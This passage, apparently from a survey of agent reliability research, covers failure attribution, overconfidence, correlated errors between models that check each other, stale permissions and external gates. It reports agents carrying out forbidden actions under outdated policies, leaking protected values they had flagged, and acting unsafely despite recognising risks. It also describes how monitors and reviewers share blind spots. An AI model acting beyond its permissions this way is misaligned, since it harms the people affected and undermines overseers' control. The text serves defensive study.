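If a log contained everything relevant, a reader should be able to find the step that caused a failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. The usual measure is step accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the chance of picking the step labelled as the earliest whose error caused the failure. *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches along the dependencies between steps, found that step in 46.0 percent of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1 percent of hand-crafted ones. It identified the right agent more often, in 68 and 73 percent of runs respectively.

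Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anomalies to Failures*, tried to recover the whole chain of errors behind a failure. Their system draws a causal error graph, linking each error to the errors it caused or made worse, and finally to the failure. It does not link harmless oddities, such as a repeated tool call. They tested it on 100 failed runs on web research, customer service and coding tasks. The best version scored 51.6 out of 100 when approximate matches counted and 20.5 when matches had to be exact. Its exact-match score for links between one error and the next was 2.0.

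The AI models that wrote the reference graphs included Claude Opus 4.7, which also powered the system's best version. The reference graphs scored 71.5 on the lenient measure when compared with graphs by human experts, so some of the system's shortfall may reflect disagreement about the right answer.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic problem with labels in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that reading a finished log can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. To find out, someone has to change the suspected cause and run the agent again.

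*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle. A model reads a failed run from a simulated back office and proposes one replacement action at one step. The benchmark restores the exact state before that step, takes the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then replays the agent's own action five times and subtracts the second success rate from the first, because some runs would succeed on a second try anyway.

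Canale and Soulis tested 13 recent models on 62 failures that averaged 66 steps. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model could repair. Labels can make the task look easier. On earlier benchmarks, always naming the last step was correct according to the labels 67 to 96 percent of the time, in research that Canale and Soulis cite. When they forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

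These results are a smaller problem for gates than for debugging. A gate needs only the information that the payment depends on the digit and the supplier record, and the runtime can save those links as they arise. But the poor scores for causal links suggest that developers shouldn't count on reconstructing the links later.

### False values marked as known

A record with every link can still contain a false entry, and a gate that checks completions does not check values marked as known. Shan and colleagues tested how accurately their system filled in a record's fields on 36 synthetic cases. It identified every unknown value and 92 percent of the conflicts, but entered the right value in only 83 percent of the fields that had one.

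An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which entries are false. Halfway through the runs in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents gave an average confidence of 77 percent, but only 31 percent of the runs succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65 percent, which was still far too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests this happens because agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. The confidence scores in that paper's tests were still useful for ranking cases.

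Lin and colleagues relay a finding that an agent's confidence about calling a tool and its confidence in the answer can err in different directions. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so, perhaps because search results are noisy and a program gives definite feedback.

Agents also misjudge when a tool would help. In calculator tests from *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 called the calculator on almost every hard arithmetic problem where it couldn't improve the answer. GPT-5.5 skipped many calls that would have helped. With the calculator, Llama 3.2 corrected 10 wrong answers but changed 219 right answers to wrong ones.

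The record should store an agent's confidence that it should make a tool call separately from its confidence in the result. An agent may be sure that it should look up a supplier but have little reason to trust the information it finds. It may also trust old information so much that it never looks for anything newer.

### Agents that make the same mistake

Developers often ask a second model to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same false claim:

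P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims are accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.3, that share is 3.7 percent.

The tests covered 15 open-weight models on five datasets. Depending on the setting, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their hidden states, it lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

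Other researchers have found the same tendency:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.
- In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one Claude model were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independent errors would predict.

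Agreement among models is still evidence that an answer is correct. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 34 models answered 169 radiology questions. They were more reliably correct on questions where they agreed more strongly (rank correlation 0.87), but on four questions they agreed strongly and few were correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defends voting among models but accepts that no measure of agreement can detect an error that every model shares.

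Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses cases in which both models accept only the false claim.

For the invoice, a second model that reads the same smudged scan may make the same mistake, and two agents that read the old supplier record will probably both call it valid. A new scan or a call to the supplier is a better check because it brings in evidence that neither agent has seen. In the uncertainty record, two opinions about the same source should count as one source.

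### Evidence that is still valid but no longer applies

An entry can be true when an agent writes it and misleading by the time of the action. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes two conditions that evidence has to meet:

usable(e, t) = valid(e, t) and applicable(e, Xₜ)

Evidence that an agent can act safely may stop applying when the agent or its surroundings change. Suppose tests have shown that a trading agent can safely trade by itself under certain market conditions, and the market is then severely disrupted. The test results are still genuine and the agent hasn't changed, but the tests covered different conditions, so they no longer justify the same freedom. The system could lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or restrict it to making recommendations.

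An expiry date would not catch a change that happens before that date. If a lookup confirms the supplier record in the morning and the supplier is sold to another company at noon, the confirmation may no longer apply, even though it is only hours old. The entry would need a link to the assumption that the supplier's owner has not changed, and someone would have to think of that assumption in advance.

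An approval can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. Shajari gives the agent's current authority a version number, called an epoch. In the paper's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, a check at execution rejects it, and the order needs a new approval. The component that carries out the action has to run this check, or an old approval could get through. Shajari tested the design on scripted scenarios in one simulated trading system, so its value elsewhere is unknown.

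In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when permissions change after an agent reads them. The new policy forbade the action in half of the 240 trials and allowed it in the rest.

| What the agent used | Forbidden actions carried out, of 120 | Permitted actions carried out, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy | 120 | 0 |
| The current policy, read again | 1 | 120 |
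| The current policy, with a version check | 0 | 83 |

The version check stopped the last forbidden action but also blocked 37 permitted ones. In a related test, agents whose outdated proposals failed the check got one chance to correct them, and none produced an acceptable replacement. Rejecting an outdated action is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to read the current facts and start again from them.

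### Warnings that the agent does not act on

Even a complete and current record doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 runs in which agents using simulated tools had done something risky. For each run, in separate tests, a model judged from a short description whether the action was risky, judged the full log, and took over the task just before the risky action.

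The models recognised over 98 percent of the risks in the descriptions and 60 to 88 percent in the logs. When they had to act, they behaved safely in only 5 to 26 percent of cases. The first two figures may overstate how well the models recognise risk, because every case was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

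ReplayRCA found a related gap in newer models, although it tested models that supervise other agents. In its second test, a supervisor watched a run without knowing whether it would fail and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failed runs after they ended but was the weakest of the five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower when it had to intervene live. Canale and Soulis conclude that skill at explaining failures can be a poor predictor of skill at preventing them.

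One remedy is to judge each proposed action separately from the task. Tang and colleagues had the same model do this in a separate call, using a short abstract description of the situation. This raised GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour from 9.1 to 72.3 percent, while only adding safety instructions to its prompt raised it to 53.6 percent. The reviewer still missed many risks, and it shares the agent's blind spots.

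Once a problem has been identified, a program can enforce a decision about it more reliably than a model can. In one experiment in *Deny Without Disabling*, attackers disguised a protected value as a report reference. A model that reviewed the drafts detected 98.7 percent of the protected values, but the value still leaked in 11 of 991 runs, including some where the model had detected it. When a program deleted the value instead, there were no leaks in 1,009 runs. In another experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, a gate outside the model reduced forbidden actions from 21 in 24 runs to none.

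These results favour a gate that the agent can't overrule. The agent may propose the payment and explain its doubts, but a separate program should look up the open entries and hold the payment if the policy requires it.

### How to measure what a record captures

To find out how much of the relevant doubt a record captures, researchers need a list of doubts that doesn't come from the record. Faults planted in a sandbox would supply one. A doubt is relevant if resolving it differently would change what the policy allows. They can then calculate:

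capture rate = relevant doubts open and linked to the action at the gate / all relevant doubts

If the record for the original invoice lists only the digit, its capture rate is one half. A record that marks everything as doubtful would have a perfect capture rate, so researchers should also count entries that don't affect the decision. Each kind of failure also needs its own measure.

| Failure | Measure |
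|---|---|
| Missing link | Share of relevant doubts with no link to the action |
| False certainty | Share of entries marked as known that are wrong |
| Shared error | How often agents that agree are wrong, compared with what independent errors would predict |
| Outdated entry | Time between a change in the facts and the reopening of the entry, and the number of actions taken in between |
| Unused warning | Share of forbidden actions that went ahead although the record held a relevant open doubt |

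Researchers can separately test whether the model relied on an input by changing only that input and running the step again. If the agent pays both when the supplier record is one day old and when it is nine months old, the agent isn't using the record's date, even though the right decision depends on that date.

Such reruns have to reproduce the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored each one several times. The restored copies always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed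 the omission.

In runs without planted faults, researchers have to estimate how many doubts there are. Two reviewers could search the same runs separately. If one finds 40 relevant doubts, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. This assumes that the reviewers miss doubts independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, as language models do, the true total is probably higher. At least one reviewer should therefore be a person working from the original sources.
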